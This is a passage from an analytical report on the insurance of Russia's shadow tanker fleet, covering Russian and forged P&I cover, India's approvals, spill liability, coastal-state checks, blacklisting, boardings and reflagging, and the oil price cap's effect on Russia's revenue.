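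Ukraine says it has found a similar scheme in Germany. Insurance Journal's *Sanctioned Russian Oil Ships Using Fake Insurance, Ukraine Says* (2026) reports, citing Ukrainian intelligence seen by Bloomberg, that sanctioned tankers carried false certificates from a "Seaguard P&I". One of the ships was the *Deyna*, which France seized in March 2026. Another was the *Paz*, and at least four more ships had similar papers, according to RBC-Ukraine. Ukraine is a party to the war and has reasons to publicise such cases, but the claim is fairly easy to check because an inspector can expose a false certificate by contacting the supposed insurer.

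Russian companies sell real policies, but some owners buy forgeries, probably partly because they are cheaper. A certificate that appears to come from Norway or Germany also looks better to a European inspector than one from Moscow, unless he checks it with the supposed insurer. Nine of AlfaStrakhovanie's 90 tankers also appeared in Ro Marine's database, and their owners may have wanted one set of papers for India and another for Denmark.

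Finally, some ships may have no insurance. Wells notes that Gabon more than doubled its ship registry in 2023 and that about 98% of its tankers were reportedly high-risk, with no identifiable owners. A registry like that has little reason to require ships to have a sound insurer. If one of these ships has an accident, the victims may have no insurer or owner to sue.

### Why India's approval matters

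A Russian policy is useful to an exporter only if the buyer's port accepts it. India's Directorate General of Shipping decides which insurers outside the International Group may cover ships that call at Indian ports. Since the price cap began, it has approved several Russian companies for limited, renewable periods. A tanker with a blue card from one of these companies can deliver to an Indian refinery much as a ship insured by a London club would. Without the approval, the exporter would need another insurer or another buyer.

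India does check shadow tankers' insurance. Wells reported that a sanctioned tanker carrying Russian oil for Indian Oil, the state refiner, had to wait outside a port in eastern India in late 2025 because the online check of its Russian insurance was delayed. But a delay like this costs the owner only a few days' earnings, which the profits of the trade easily cover.

Very few governments have to accept Russian cover for the system to work. China took 36% of the oil that shadow tankers carried in June 2026 and India took 18%, according to KSE's July tracker, and another 40% had no known destination. Europe's refusal matters much less, because the oil doesn't go there. According to FleetLeaks, S&P Global found no Russian-insured oil or chemical tankers among the ships that unloaded in the Netherlands in November 2026, so it doesn't expect the EU's proposed ban on such ships to have much immediate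 effect.

This gives India some of the control over tanker insurance that the coalition lost. India could ask Russian insurers for audited accounts, proof of what the RNRC covers, or a deposit in an Indian bank, and the exporters would have a strong reason to comply. India also has a long coast and would suffer from a bad spill. But it has so far benefited from cheap oil, and strict demands would reduce the number of ships that can deliver it.

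### Iranian oil in 2012

Governments had replaced Western tanker insurance once before. From 1 July 2012, the EU forbade its firms to insure tankers carrying Iranian oil. The clubs bought their reinsurance largely through London, so even clubs outside the EU could no longer offer their usual cover. Japan and India wanted to keep importing that oil.

Japan's parliament passed a law that June under which the government guaranteed up to about $7.6 billion in liabilities for each tanker bringing Iranian crude to Japan, far more than the clubs would pay for an oil spill. India's state-owned insurers offered $50 million for damage to the ship and $50 million for liability to others. The liability cover was less than the Civil Liability Convention requires for the largest tankers, but India accepted it for voyages to its own ports.

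Japan and India kept importing Iranian crude, though less of it. Iran's crude exports fell by more than half between 2011 and 2013, but American sanctions were a large part of the reason, because Washington threatened to cut off foreign banks unless their governments reduced purchases. It is hard to say how much the insurance ban added. No major spill seems to have tested either the Japanese guarantee or the Indian policies before the EU suspended its ban in January 2014.

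The designers of the price cap should have learned from the 2012 episode that a government that wants the oil can replace the insurance within weeks. The governments that provided cover then also had the coasts most at risk, so they had a reason to pay claims. Japan's guarantee was probably safer for a Japanese fisherman than an ordinary club policy. For Russian oil, the exporting state backs the cover, and much of the risk falls on countries along the route, such as Denmark, that neither buy nor sell the oil.

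### Would a Russian insurer pay?

Suppose the tanker from Athens has a new owner in Dubai and a Russian insurance policy, and it runs aground off Denmark with a full cargo. Claims for the clean-up and lost income reach $1.2 billion.

Under the Civil Liability Convention, Danish victims can claim the treaty amount of a little over $50 million directly from the insurer, whatever the terms of the policy. Russia is a party to the convention, so it should enforce a Danish judgment. But Russian law lets sanctioned Russian companies bring such disputes before Russian courts, and a Danish municipality might wait years for a result.

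The owner owes more than the treaty amount only if a court finds that it caused the damage intentionally or recklessly. Claimants would then seek the rest of the policy's cover, but the insurer could invoke an exclusion clause. Hilgenstock and colleagues relay reports that some policies involving Ingosstrakh and other Russian insurers exclude cover if the voyage breaches sanctions. An insurer might use such a clause to refuse a claim because the oil sold for more than the price cap, although the cap doesn't legally bind a ship with no link to the coalition. Western insurers use similar clauses, but shadow tankers routinely carry oil sold above the cap, so their insurers would nearly always have this excuse.

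The same clause can't defeat a direct claim for the treaty amount if the insurer really issued a blue card. The certificates missing from the Russian databases are therefore more worrying than the wording of the policies.

Even if the insurer agrees to pay, a Danish bank will probably refuse the transfer if the insurer or the RNRC is under sanctions. Hilgenstock and colleagues think anyone in the sanctioning countries would find it difficult, if not impossible, to accept money from such a company. That may be too pessimistic, since a government can license an exception and would be under heavy pressure to do so after a spill. But victims would have to wait for the licence, and the insurer could blame Western sanctions for the delay.

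Hilgenstock and colleagues also argue that Russian insurers have no strong incentive to pay anyone in a country that Russia officially calls "unfriendly". The insurers do have some reason to pay treaty claims, because India might withdraw its approval from a company that openly defaulted on one. Fifty million dollars would be a modest price for keeping the Indian market. There is no similar pressure to pay sums above the treaty amount, because a refusal would look like an ordinary contract dispute.

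In guidance reported in December 2026, the European Commission confirmed that EU insurers may pay third-party claims for damage caused by a ship that the EU has since blacklisted, and that European banks may process the money. According to PortNews, the damage must have happened before the ship was blacklisted and while the policy was valid, and the claimant must not be under sanctions. This protects victims of ships that had an EU insurer until recently. It does not help victims of a tanker insured in Moscow, because the guidance does not cover payments by Russian insurers.

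Ships that have just lost EU cover may have a gap in their insurance. The Commission expects designation to end a ship's insurance contract, but the Civil Liability Convention can keep the insurer liable to victims for three months after it gives notice of termination. If the ship spills oil in those three months, it may be unclear which rule takes precedence.

Some people suspect that Western money supports the Russian policies. Ville Niinistö, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, says that Russia launders insurance through intermediaries and ultimately "European and Western banking organisations", according to Vesti.bg, a Bulgarian news site that draws on a Politico report. An unnamed analyst at Deft9 Solutions, an intelligence company, thinks that part of the risk probably returns to European markets through reinsurance and other financial contracts. He argues that Russia cannot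 afford to insure 1,700 ships by itself. The public evidence for these claims is thin. Neither man named a bank or produced a contract, and 1,700 is roughly ten times the number of shadow tankers that KSE sees carrying Russian oil in a month.

Even if hidden Western reinsurance existed, it would be of doubtful value to victims. A European reinsurer that discovered it was covering a sanctioned tanker would have both a legal duty and a financial motive to refuse the claim.

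### What happened after real accidents

Very few accidents have tested Russian cover. The best-documented case dates from November 2007, when a storm broke the small Russian tanker *Volgoneft 139* in two in the Kerch Strait, between the Black Sea and the Sea of Azov. Russia itself suffered the damage. It had let the tanker sail with 3 million SDR of cover from Ingosstrakh, two thirds of the treaty minimum, which had risen to 4.51 million four years earlier. The owner went bankrupt. Russian courts at first accepted the lower figure, which led to a long dispute with the international compensation fund over the missing 1.51 million SDR.

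In December 2024, another storm in the same strait wrecked two more old river tankers, *Volgoneft 212* and *Volgoneft 239*, which were carrying a total of about 9,000 tons of heavy fuel oil. One sailor died, and thousands of tons of oil reached the sea and beaches. Russia's environmental regulator put the damage at about 85 billion roubles, or roughly $1 billion, and sued the owners. Owners of half-century-old river tankers don't have that much money, and the treaty requires insurance of only 4.51 million SDR, about $6 million, for ships of this size. These were domestic ships and not part of the shadow fleet by KSE's test, but they show how large the bill can be even when each tanker holds less than a twentieth of a full Aframax cargo.

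The *Pablo* came closer to the usual picture of a shadow tanker. It was 26 years old, flew Gabon's flag and had carried Iranian oil. In May 2023 it exploded off Malaysia, and three crew members were never found. No insurer came forward, and the authorities could not get the owner to take responsibility, so the wreck stayed there for months. The ship had already delivered its cargo, but with full tanks the explosion could have caused one of the worst spills in the region's history.

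The *Andromeda Star* was also empty when it collided with a cargo ship off northern Denmark in March 2024, on its way to load at Primorsk. It was about 15 years old, and outsiders had trouble finding out who insured it. There was no spill, so there was no large claim. The case shows how little a coastal state knows about the insurance of ships that pass its shores. It does not prove that shadow tankers have bad insurance, though people often cite it as proof.

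Finnish authorities believe that on 25 December 2024 the tanker *Eagle S* dragged its anchor across the Gulf of Finland and cut a power cable to Estonia and several telecommunications cables. Prosecutors put the repair costs at 60 million euros or more. In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case, including the cable owners' claims for compensation, because it lacked jurisdiction over damage outside Finland's territorial waters.

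Better liability insurance might not have helped the cable owners much. The treaties that let victims claim directly from an insurer cover pollution and wrecks, not cable damage, so the cable owners first had to establish in some court that the shipowner was liable. A Group club would probably have given security to free the ship quickly, and the cable owners could then have claimed against that security. The *Eagle S* was carrying petrol, which is not a persistent oil, so even a spill of its cargo would have been outside the Civil Liability Convention.

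In March 2026 an explosion left the *Arctic Metagaz*, a Russian gas carrier holding almost 60,000 tons of liquefied gas, drifting in the Mediterranean for more than a month. Russia carried out no rescue even though the ship flew its flag, and Libya, Malta and Italy had to deal with it, according to CREA research summarised in Babel's *Study*. It isn't clear who will repay the three countries.

None of these accidents involved a full cargo of crude on a foreign coast, so Russian cover for that case remains untested. People disagree about whether the RNRC would pay, but neither side can cite a large foreign claim that it has settled or refused.

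### Who pays for a large spill

A large tanker spill can cost well over a billion dollars. The insurer Allianz has quoted about $860 million to $1.6 billion for clean-up and compensation. After the *Prestige* lost most of its 77,000 tons of heavy fuel oil off Spain in 2002, Spanish courts put the damage at nearly 1.6 billion euros. The ships with the weakest cover are also more likely to have such an accident, because they tend to be older. Hilgenstock and colleagues found that among tankers that carried Russian oil in 2024, 24.2% of those without Group cover were over 20 years old, compared with 7.6% of those with it.

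The *Prestige* also shows that victims can have trouble collecting from a Group club. The London P&I Club put up about 23 million euros, the treaty amount, then spent many years in court fighting Spain's claim for up to $1 billion, partly by arguing that its contract required it to pay only after the owner had paid. Western cover gives claimants a solvent insurer they can sue in a reliable court, but it doesn't guarantee that a large claim will be paid promptly or in full.

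In many countries the IOPC Funds, which oil importers finance, pay most of the cost of a large spill, whoever insured the ship. Denmark and the other EU states on the Baltic belong to the Funds' top tier, so the total available for a spill there is 750 million SDR, or about $1 billion. Under a voluntary agreement, TOPIA 2006, owners in Group clubs repay half of what the top-tier fund pays for spills from their ships. Owners of tankers with Russian cover do not take part.

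For the 60,000-ton tanker, a spill in Danish waters that used up the full 750 million SDR would divide as follows.

| Who bears the cost (millions of SDR) | Group-insured tanker | Tanker whose insurer does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Shipowner and insurer | 312.7 | 0 |
| Oil importers, through the 1992 Fund | 163.8 | 203.0 |
| Oil importers, through the top-tier fund | 273.5 | 547.0 |
| Total paid to victims | 750.0 | 750.0 |

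Danish victims would receive the same amount in both cases, though perhaps more slowly in the second. Companies that import oil by sea, most of them outside Russia, would pay the extra 313 million SDR (about $420 million), in effect giving shadow tankers free reinsurance. If claims came to $1.2 billion, victims would still be almost $200 million short, and only then would it matter to them whether the tanker had a billion-dollar policy that a court could enforce.

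Victims elsewhere have less protection. India belongs to the 1992 Fund but not to the top tier, so the limit there is 203 million SDR, about $275 million. Neither Indonesia, whose waters many of these tankers pass through on the way to China, nor mainland China belongs to the Fund. If the insurer fails and the owner disappears, local people and the government there pay for nearly everything. The Funds cover only damage from persistent oil, so they would pay nothing for a cut cable, a damaged bridge or a petrol spill.

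## Inspections, blacklists and boardings by states

Countries along the tanker routes would bear much of the damage from an accident involving a badly insured ship, so they acted themselves once Western insurers had lost their influence over the trade. They asked passing ships for proof of insurance, blacklisted tankers and insurers, pressed foreign registries to drop suspect ships and eventually sent soldiers aboard. Türkiye started before the price cap took effect, but most of the ships it stopped were not the badly insured ones.

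### A letter for the Bosphorus

In a notice of 16 November 2022, the Turkish government told owners of oil tankers that from the start of December they would need a letter from their P&I insurer to pass through the Bosphorus and the Dardanelles, the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. The insurer had to promise that its cover would stay in force under any circumstances while the ship was in Turkish waters.

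The Turkish government worried that an accident could close the straits while an insurer refused or delayed payment, according to Mondaq's *Letter from the Ministry of Transport and Infrastructure*. The price cap gave it more reason to worry. Western policies suspend cover for voyages that breach sanctions, so a trader's false attestation could have left Istanbul with an uninsured spill.

The clubs refused to write the letter. UK P&I Club's *Request from the Turkish authorities for confirmatory letters of P&I cover* (2022) explains that they would have had to promise cover even to an owner who knowingly broke sanctions, and that this promise could itself have breached EU, UK and US law.

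By 9 December, 28 loaded crude tankers were waiting to leave the Black Sea, according to S&P Global's *Tanker backlog builds in Turkish Straits as sanctions insurance impasse continues* (2022). Almost all of them carried Kazakh oil, which the cap didn't cover, and most of it was going to Italy, France and Greece. Delays had grown from three days to ten, partly because of the normal winter slowdown. The freight rate from the Black Sea to the Mediterranean was about $6 a ton higher than before the notice, or roughly $860,000 more for a cargo of 135,000 tons.

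Lin cited sources who said that the hold-ups had not affected cargoes of Russian Urals crude. The first tanker through under the new rule was the *Vladimir Tikhonov*, for which the Russian insurer Ingosstrakh had written a suitable letter on 29 November, as Saul (2022) reported. Ingosstrakh didn't try to win the clubs' customers, though. It refused to sell short-term cover to ships stuck at the Bosphorus, according to *Russia Insurer Ingosstrakh Has No Plans to Fill Insurance Gap* (Soldatkin, 2022). Türkiye was in effect letting ships through according to whether their insurers would sign a broad promise, although the insurers that refused were the most likely to honour one.

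The two sides reached a deal on 13 December. Under the new wording, insurers no longer accepted liability in all circumstances, and 22 of the 26 tankers that had arrived at the Bosphorus had by then presented a letter, according to Reuters' *Turkey Reaches Deal Over New Tanker Insurance Regulations* (2022). Türkiye continued to require the letter, but without the promise that would have made it stronger than an ordinary certificate. Tankers still need a letter in 2026, and the Turkish transport ministry must have approved the insurer in its port database, according to Mondaq's *Türk Boğazları P&I Sigortası Teyit Mektubu ve Muafiyet Rehberi*.

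Türkiye's right to hold the ships is doubtful. The Montreux Convention of 1936 gives merchant ships free passage through the straits in peacetime, whatever their cargo. The owners waited anyway, because Turkish traffic controllers decide when a large tanker may enter the Bosphorus and there is no other way out of the Black Sea. No Nordic government has that kind of control over the exit from the Baltic.

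### What a coastal state may do to a passing ship

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which binds Russia and all the European coastal states, gives a government less power over a foreign ship the further the ship is from land.

| Where the ship is | What the coastal state may do |
|---|---|
| In port | Demand insurance certificates, inspect the ship, detain it or refuse it entry |
| Territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles out | Let it pass if its passage is "innocent"; inspect or detain it on clear grounds that it broke pollution rules during the passage |
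| A strait used for international navigation | Let it pass; act if it breaks safety or pollution rules and causes or threatens major damage |
| Exclusive economic zone, up to 200 nautical miles out | Ask for its identity and ports of call if it seems to have broken pollution rules; inspect it after a substantial discharge; detain it after one that causes or threatens major damage |
| Anywhere outside territorial waters | Send a warship to board it on reasonable suspicion that it has no nationality |

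It is less clear whether a state may stop a passing tanker for lacking insurance. The Civil Liability Convention requires its members to check the insurance of tankers that use their ports, but doesn't mention those that sail past. Brookings argues that Article 220 of the Law of the Sea Convention lets a state stop an uninsured tanker in its territorial sea, because compulsory insurance is among the "generally accepted" international rules on pollution that passing ships must obey. That reading is reasonable, but the Law of the Sea Convention doesn't define "generally accepted".

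Even on this reading, the state needs clear grounds to believe that the ship has broken a rule. A tanker with a Russian certificate under the Civil Liability Convention has a good defence, since other members must recognise it. The state would have to show that the certificate is missing or forged, which is hard to do by radio.

Geography also makes it harder for coastal states to stop tankers. Finland and Estonia have kept their territorial seas narrow enough to leave a corridor down the Gulf of Finland, so a tanker from Primorsk can leave the Gulf without entering either country's waters. It must cross Danish waters to reach the North Sea, but Denmark promised in an 1857 treaty not to detain ships in its straits.

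### Questions by radio

On 16 December 2024, twelve northern European countries agreed to "disrupt and deter" the shadow fleet. Six of them (Britain, Denmark, Sweden, Poland, Finland and Estonia) told their maritime authorities to request proof of insurance from suspect ships in the English Channel, the Danish straits and the Gulf of Finland, according to the joint statement published by the Government of Iceland. Finland had started its checks, which were voluntary, five days earlier, as Shipping Telegraph's *Baltic and North Sea states target Russian shadow fleet with insurance check* reported.

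A captain can ignore the request, but the six states said they would record which ships chose not to respond and act on the information with their partners. Estonia's prime minister said more bluntly that uncooperative ships would go on a sanctions list or be boarded, according to Maritime Professional's *Western States to Ramp up Pressure on Russian 'shadow fleet'* (2024). Listing is the easier threat to carry out, because a government can close its own ports to a ship without having authority over it.

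Estonia had questioned more than 500 ships by April 2025, and Britain more than 600 by January 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *The shadow fleet is undermining the maritime order more brazenly than ever*. These totals count requests and don't show how many ships answered or how many answers were true.

The insurance checks have been useful mainly as a source of information. Lloyd's List could track the rise of Soglasie and Balance Insurance because tankers in the Baltic now report their insurers. But an owner can satisfy the checks with a Russian policy, or with a forged Norwegian one unless someone verifies it with Norway. Türkiye decides which insurers it will accept, while the six northern states have no common list of accepted insurers.

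Craig Kennedy, a scholar at Harvard, had proposed a tougher version in May 2024. Brookings describes his plan for a "shadow-free zone" in the Baltic, in which owners would publish their insurance, insurers would publish their accounts and the US Treasury would immediately sanction any tanker that did not comply. The plan depends on the Treasury's willingness to act, and when Brookings published its analysis, the second Trump administration had not sanctioned any more tankers in the Russian trade.

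### Blacklisting ships

The EU had 632 ships on its list after its 20th package of sanctions in April 2026 and 673 after the 21st in July. It began by listing tankers and has since moved on to the businesses that serve them. In July it listed its first bunker vessels, which refuel other ships at sea, according to The Maritime Executive's *EU Expands Shipping and Tanker Bans in 21st Russian Sanctions Package*. It also sanctioned a crewing agency, as Schuler reported.

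A government that designates a ship gives orders only to its own ports, companies and banks, which makes the legal basis simple but limits the effect. A tanker that sails from Primorsk to India with a Russian insurer and a Dubai manager may not need anything from Europe. American designation reaches further because most oil trades in dollars, and a foreign bank that handles money for a designated ship risks losing its own access to dollars. Brookings notes that American designations have coincided with large drops in the volumes that tankers export. The United States designated 216 Russian-controlled ships between February 2022 and January 2025.

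The United States blacklisted about 180 ships on one day in January 2025, so the quarterly figures around that date are the closest available thing to a test of blacklisting's effect. The volumes and ship counts below come from *The Role of the Russian Flag in Shadow Fleet Operations*, by Petrenko, Kravtsev and colleagues, and the shares and averages are calculated from them.

| Quarter | Russian oil on shadow tankers (million barrels) | Share of Russia's seaborne exports | Shadow tankers in use | Barrels per tanker |
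|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 344.0 | 67% | 369 | 0.93m |
| Q1 2025 | 300.7 | 59% | 360 | 0.84m |
| Q2 2025 | 275.0 | 53% | 326 | 0.84m |
| Q3 2025 | 283.0 | 54% | 320 | 0.88m |
| Q4 2025 | 303.5 | 59% | 355 | 0.85m |
| Q1 2026 | 289.4 | 58% | 342 | 0.85m |

Shadow tankers carried a fifth less oil in the second quarter of 2025 than in the last quarter of 2024. Russia's total exports hardly changed, so the oil had moved to other ships. The American blacklist surely caused some of this shift, but Urals crude was also below the $60 price cap for much of the period, which favoured Western-insured tankers. The figures can't separate the two causes.

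Each working tanker also carried about a tenth less per quarter than before. Longer waits and extra transfers at sea, which one would expect after a designation, would have this effect. I would not give the drop much weight, though, because the average had also been 0.83 million barrels in the first quarter of 2024, before most of the listings.

The averages also leave out tankers that loaded nothing all quarter, the ones designation hurt most. Most listed tankers loaded no Russian oil in December 2025, so designation seems to take a fair number of ships out of the trade, at least for a while. The other listed tankers still carried almost half of Russia's oil exports in June 2026.

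The tanker *Altura* kept working after the EU listed it in October 2025. A Turkish company bought it the next month. In March 2026, a naval drone hit it as it approached the Bosphorus with 27 Turkish crew and a reported 140,000 tons of crude, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Europeans vow to get tougher on Russia’s shadow fleet of oil tankers* (2026).

Exporters have mostly responded to sanctions on their ships by buying more and reorganizing the companies behind the old ones. In November 2026 the EU listed two managers of companies that own tankers already under sanctions, several of them formerly part of Sovcomflot, Russia's state shipping company (Schuler, 2026, *EU Targets Shadow Fleet Shipowners, Managers and Insurers in New Russia Sanctions*). The EU has also tried to cut off the supply of ships. Its 20th sanctions package banned European owners from selling tankers to Russia,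 though some may have sold early because they expected the ban, according to The Maritime Executive's *Europe Launches 20th Sanctions Round Against Russia* (2026).

### Blacklisting insurers

In January 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned Ingosstrakh and AlfaStrakhovanie. This was sensible because one insurer serves dozens of tankers, and a government has to sanction it only once. A sanctioned insurer also has trouble collecting premiums, buying reinsurance or paying claims through any bank that needs dollars.

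The EU later listed other Russian insurers, including Soglasie. On 16 November 2026, it listed Balance Insurance for covering the tanker *Garuda*. According to Schuler, the EU froze any assets Balance has in Europe and barred Europeans from providing it with money or other resources. Balance is a Moscow company that insures Russian cargoes bound for Asia, so it probably had few assets in Europe.

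Sanctions on insurers have so far shifted business between companies more than they have reduced it. AlfaStrakhovanie was still one of the main known insurers of shadow tankers nearly a year and a half after the US sanctioned it, while other shipowners moved to insurers that were not under sanctions. New insurers are easy to find because much of the risk ends up with the same state reinsurer. The supply of insurance would be much tighter if India refused cover from sanctioned insurers. The sanctions also make it harder for coastal states to collect from an insurer after a spill.

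### The proposed ban on Russian-insured tankers

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a broader rule on 23 November 2026 as part of a 22nd sanctions package: "We are proposing to ban all tanker vessels which are insured in ..." (PortNews, 2026). The package would also add more than 70 ships to the EU's list. By early December the member states had not adopted the package, and any one of them can block it.

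According to FleetLeaks, the Commission has not defined "insured in Russia". The plainest reading covers a ship whose P&I insurer is a Russian company. A wider one would also cover a ship whose small foreign insurer passes its risk to Russia's state reinsurer, though officials could rarely prove this. The insurers of many shadow tankers are unknown, so the rule's effect also depends partly on how it treats a ship that names no insurer. If the burden of proof falls on the EU, an owner can escape the ban by not naming an insurer or by showing a forged certificate from another country.

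"Ban" could also mean different things, since the Commission hasn't said how it would enforce one. If it means barring ships from EU ports and services, as it does for listed ships, it would change little at first, because most shadow tankers with known Russian insurance are already under sanctions and Russian crude no longer goes to Europe by sea. But it would cut off newly acquired tankers sooner. An owner who buys an unlisted tanker can now use European services until the EU lists the ship. Under the new rule, those services would stop on the day the owner took out a Russian policy for it.

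A ban on passing through EU waters would matter far more because it would cover the Danish straits, but it would conflict with the right of passage and with the treaty duty to recognise Russian certificates.

### Flags and boardings

A ship's flag protects it from foreign warships, so European and American diplomats also asked small registries to remove sanctioned tankers, and many did. In August 2025 Panama set an age limit for ships joining its registry. Gambia and the Comoros, whose flags many shadow tankers had flown, also began to turn them away.

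Many of the owners moved their ships to less demanding registries, and some claimed a flag they didn't have. Brookings found that by mid-December 2025, Sierra Leone's flag had become the most common among 228 tankers that had carried crude from Russia's Baltic ports earlier that year. Thirty-six of the tankers flew it, and another 27 were sailing under false flags.

If a ship flies a false flag and the registry says it has no record of the ship, the ship may have no nationality, and a warship can board it outside territorial waters to check. Lawyers disagree about what the boarding state may do next. It can usually send the ship on or hold it for safety defects, but it needs a basis in its own law to confiscate the ship or its oil.

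The results so far reflect this uncertainty. Estonia detained the *Kiwala* in April 2025 and released it about two weeks later, once its papers were in order. A month later Estonia tried to stop the *Jaguar*, which ignored its orders and continued towards Russia while a Russian fighter jet briefly entered Estonian airspace. French forces boarded the *Boracay* that September, and the ship sailed again within days, although prosecutors pursued its captain for refusing to obey orders.

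Boardings became more common in 2026. In March, Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, announced that British forces could board shadow tankers in UK waters. The Maritime Executive reported that by May they had not attempted it, because of the Attorney General's legal concerns. It also reported that the Netherlands was preparing an emergency law to let it seize falsely flagged ships.

By December France's foreign minister had counted 18 inspections in all. Based on figures in *Share of Russian-flagged shadow tankers jumps from 3% to 21%* (Kravtsev, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026), about 50 shadow tankers carried oil from Russia's Baltic ports in February alone. Most voyages therefore go undisturbed, and the usual penalty is a delay. Two weeks' detention would cost an Aframax about $1.2 million at August's freight rates. If one voyage in twenty ended that way, the average cost would be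 about $60,000 a voyage, compared with a gain of $2.8 million from giving up Western insurance at July's oil price. Boardings alone would change an owner's mind only if they were much more frequent or ended in the loss of the ship.

These measures did change the choice of flag. For most of the war, Russia had kept its distance from the ships it used. Then the Russian flag's share of the shadow fleet rose from 3% in May 2025 to 21% in February 2026, according to Kravtsev and colleagues. This seems to be a share of the oil carried. By number of ships, Russian-flagged tankers already made up 19% of the shadow fleet in the second quarter of 2025, but most were small. Larger ships then joined them, and by early 2026 there were 29 Aframaxes and 11 Suezmaxes under the Russian flag, up from 8 and 4 in the spring of 2025.

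Of the 82 tankers that exported oil under the Russian flag in the first quarter of 2026, 18 had previously used a false flag and 13 had no flag that Petrenko and colleagues could identify. One had changed flag nine times since 2022. Like RUSI, they say tankers moved to the Russian flag because of the boardings and the pressure on registries, which is consistent with the timing.

A tanker with a genuine Russian flag is much harder to stop. A foreign navy can't board it on the grounds that it is stateless, and Russia can treat interference as an act against Russia. Russian warships have begun to escort tankers through the Baltic and the English Channel, according to the Atlantic Council. They can't accompany every ship if dozens leave the Baltic each month and come back empty, but a navy that doesn't know which tankers have protection has to be careful with all of them. Still, in January 2026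 American forces seized the *Marinera* in the North Atlantic even though it had switched to the Russian flag during the chase.

Now that these ships fly its flag, Russia has to certify them and answer for their condition, and it can't easily deny a connection with one that runs aground. Reflagging also took the ships further from Western insurance, since all known insurers of Russian-flagged shadow tankers are Russian.

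### Making flag states demand better insurance

A Brookings proposal, which builds on one from the Kyiv School of Economics, would put pressure on flag states and use insurance as the test. Tankers would have to disclose their P&I insurance when passing through the Gulf of Finland, the Danish straits, the English Channel, the Strait of Gibraltar or the Aegean. Insurers would have to publish three years of audited accounts, a satisfactory credit rating and proof of reinsurance. Governments would automatically sanction ships that did not meet these requirements and hold registries, classification societies and charterers liable for spills. Registries that still refused to comply would face secondary sanctions, which are penalties on foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned party.

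The authors expect this to revive the price cap. They argue that no reputable insurer would cover a tanker that broke the cap, so a tanker that needs such an insurer has to obey it.

They tested the idea on 333 crude voyages from Primorsk and Ust-Luga in the first half of 2025. The model sorts flag states by how much pressure it would take to make them enforce the rules, then moves oil from non-compliant to compliant ships as the pressure rises. The rows below are cumulative. The 212 million is inferred from the value of the oil.

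| Scenario | Baltic crude exports (million barrels) | On compliant ships | Russia's tax revenue from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened, with a $60 cap | 263 | 98 | – |
| Cap of $47.60 from the start | 263 | 98 | −5.6% |
| Diplomatic pressure on flag states | 263 | 172 | −10.4% |
| Secondary sanctions and liability for spills | 240 | about 212 | −12.7% |
| Physical intervention against ships | 235 | 230 | −14.0% |

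The lower cap, which the EU and Britain have since adopted, accounts for 5.6 points of the loss. The insurance requirement adds 4.8 points with diplomacy alone and 8.4 points with all measures combined.

But the last two results look too low. In the final scenario, Brookings values the 5 million barrels on non-compliant ships at $1.9 billion, which is $380 a barrel. The figure makes sense if it also includes the 28 million barrels that no longer leave the Baltic, priced as though Russia had sold them. If Russia can't sell those barrels through other ports, its revenue from this trade would fall by about a quarter, not counting any gain from higher world prices on its other exports.

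I have more doubts about the second scenario, in which diplomacy is supposed to move 74 million barrels onto compliant ships. Tankers flagged in Panama made 74 of the non-compliant voyages and those flagged in Liberia made 21. At the average cargo size, these two flags account for nearly all of that oil. Panama has since tightened its rules, and shadow tankers were leaving Liberia's flag as well, but the compliant share of the trade did not jump to two thirds. Many of the ships moved to the flags of Sierra Leone, Cameroon and Russia. The paper acknowledges that its data predate these changes and warns that ships will keep moving to more permissive registries unless the pressure covers all of them.

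The Russian flag is the obvious gap, since Russia won't reject its own insurers. The model groups Russian-flagged ships with falsely flagged ones as "unreliable" and relies on physical intervention against both. Intervention is plausible against a ship with no nationality, but much less plausible against one accompanied by a Russian warship.

A tanker can also have good insurance without complying with the price cap. The Chinese club that has applied to join the International Group is a sound insurer, and its government doesn't apply the cap. A flag state could reasonably accept a policy from it, and the oil would still sell at the market price. Russian insurers would probably fail the proposed test because the international rating agencies have withdrawn from Russia, whether or not the state reinsurer could pay the treaty amount. India or Panama might reasonably see the test as a sanctions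 rule presented as an environmental one, and Brookings needs their cooperation to make it "generally accepted".

The proposal is better as a safety measure. European coasts would be safer if every passing tanker had an insurer with audited accounts and real reinsurance, even if Russia lost no money. For that purpose, Europe could accept a Russian insurer that deposited enough money in a neutral bank to pay a spill claim. But this arrangement would also make the shadow fleet more respectable, so a government that wants to shrink the fleet is unlikely to offer it.

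## How much oil revenue Russia lost and what insurance contributed

In March 2023 Russia's main export crude sold for about $44 a barrel, while comparable North Sea oil cost $78. Russia's revenue from oil exports was about 40% lower than before the invasion, and Western officials cited this as evidence that the price cap worked.

But at least four things lowered Russia's oil income. Europe stopped buying, which left Russia with fewer customers. Shipping the oil to India and China instead took longer and cost more. The cap limited what sellers could charge if they used Western ships or insurance. Later, governments sanctioned individual tankers and the largest producers. The effects of the first three are hard to separate because the EU's import embargo on crude and the cap on crude began on the same day, and the embargo and caps on refined products began together two months later. Comparing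 prices before and after therefore measures the combined effect of the embargo and the cap.

### The discount in March 2023

*The Impact of the 2022 Oil Embargo and Price Cap* (Kilian, Rapson and Schipper, 2024) compares January 2022, before the invasion, with March 2023, when both measures had taken full effect. It uses tanker-tracking data and price estimates from two reporting agencies, Argus and Platts. Russia's crude exports had risen by about 18% in volume, so the loss came from the price. The discount on Urals crude at the Russian port grew from about $2 a barrel below the world price to $34.

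They attribute about $15 of this $32 increase to transport. Shipping and insuring a barrel of Urals cost about $2 to Rotterdam in January 2022 and about $17 to India in March 2023.

They built a model to test whether the buyers' bargaining power could explain the other $17. In the model, Europe's departure splits the oil market, so that only India buys Urals and only China buys ESPO, the main grade from Russia's Pacific ports. Both countries can also buy oil elsewhere, so they can push down the price of Russian oil by buying less of it. A buyer's α is 1 if it has no such power and 0.5 if it has the full power of a sole buyer. The March 2023 prices imply an α of 0.87 for India and 0.83 for China, so moderate bargaining power is enough to produce the discount.

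The model leaves out the price cap. Urals was selling well below $60, so anyone could lawfully carry it with Western insurance at the market price, and a $60 limit doesn't explain why a seller accepts $44. The timing is also evidence against the cap as the cause of the discount. Urals had already sold at a discount of $20 to $35 for most of 2022, before the cap existed, and the discount shrank later in 2023, when Urals rose above $60 and the cap should have mattered most.

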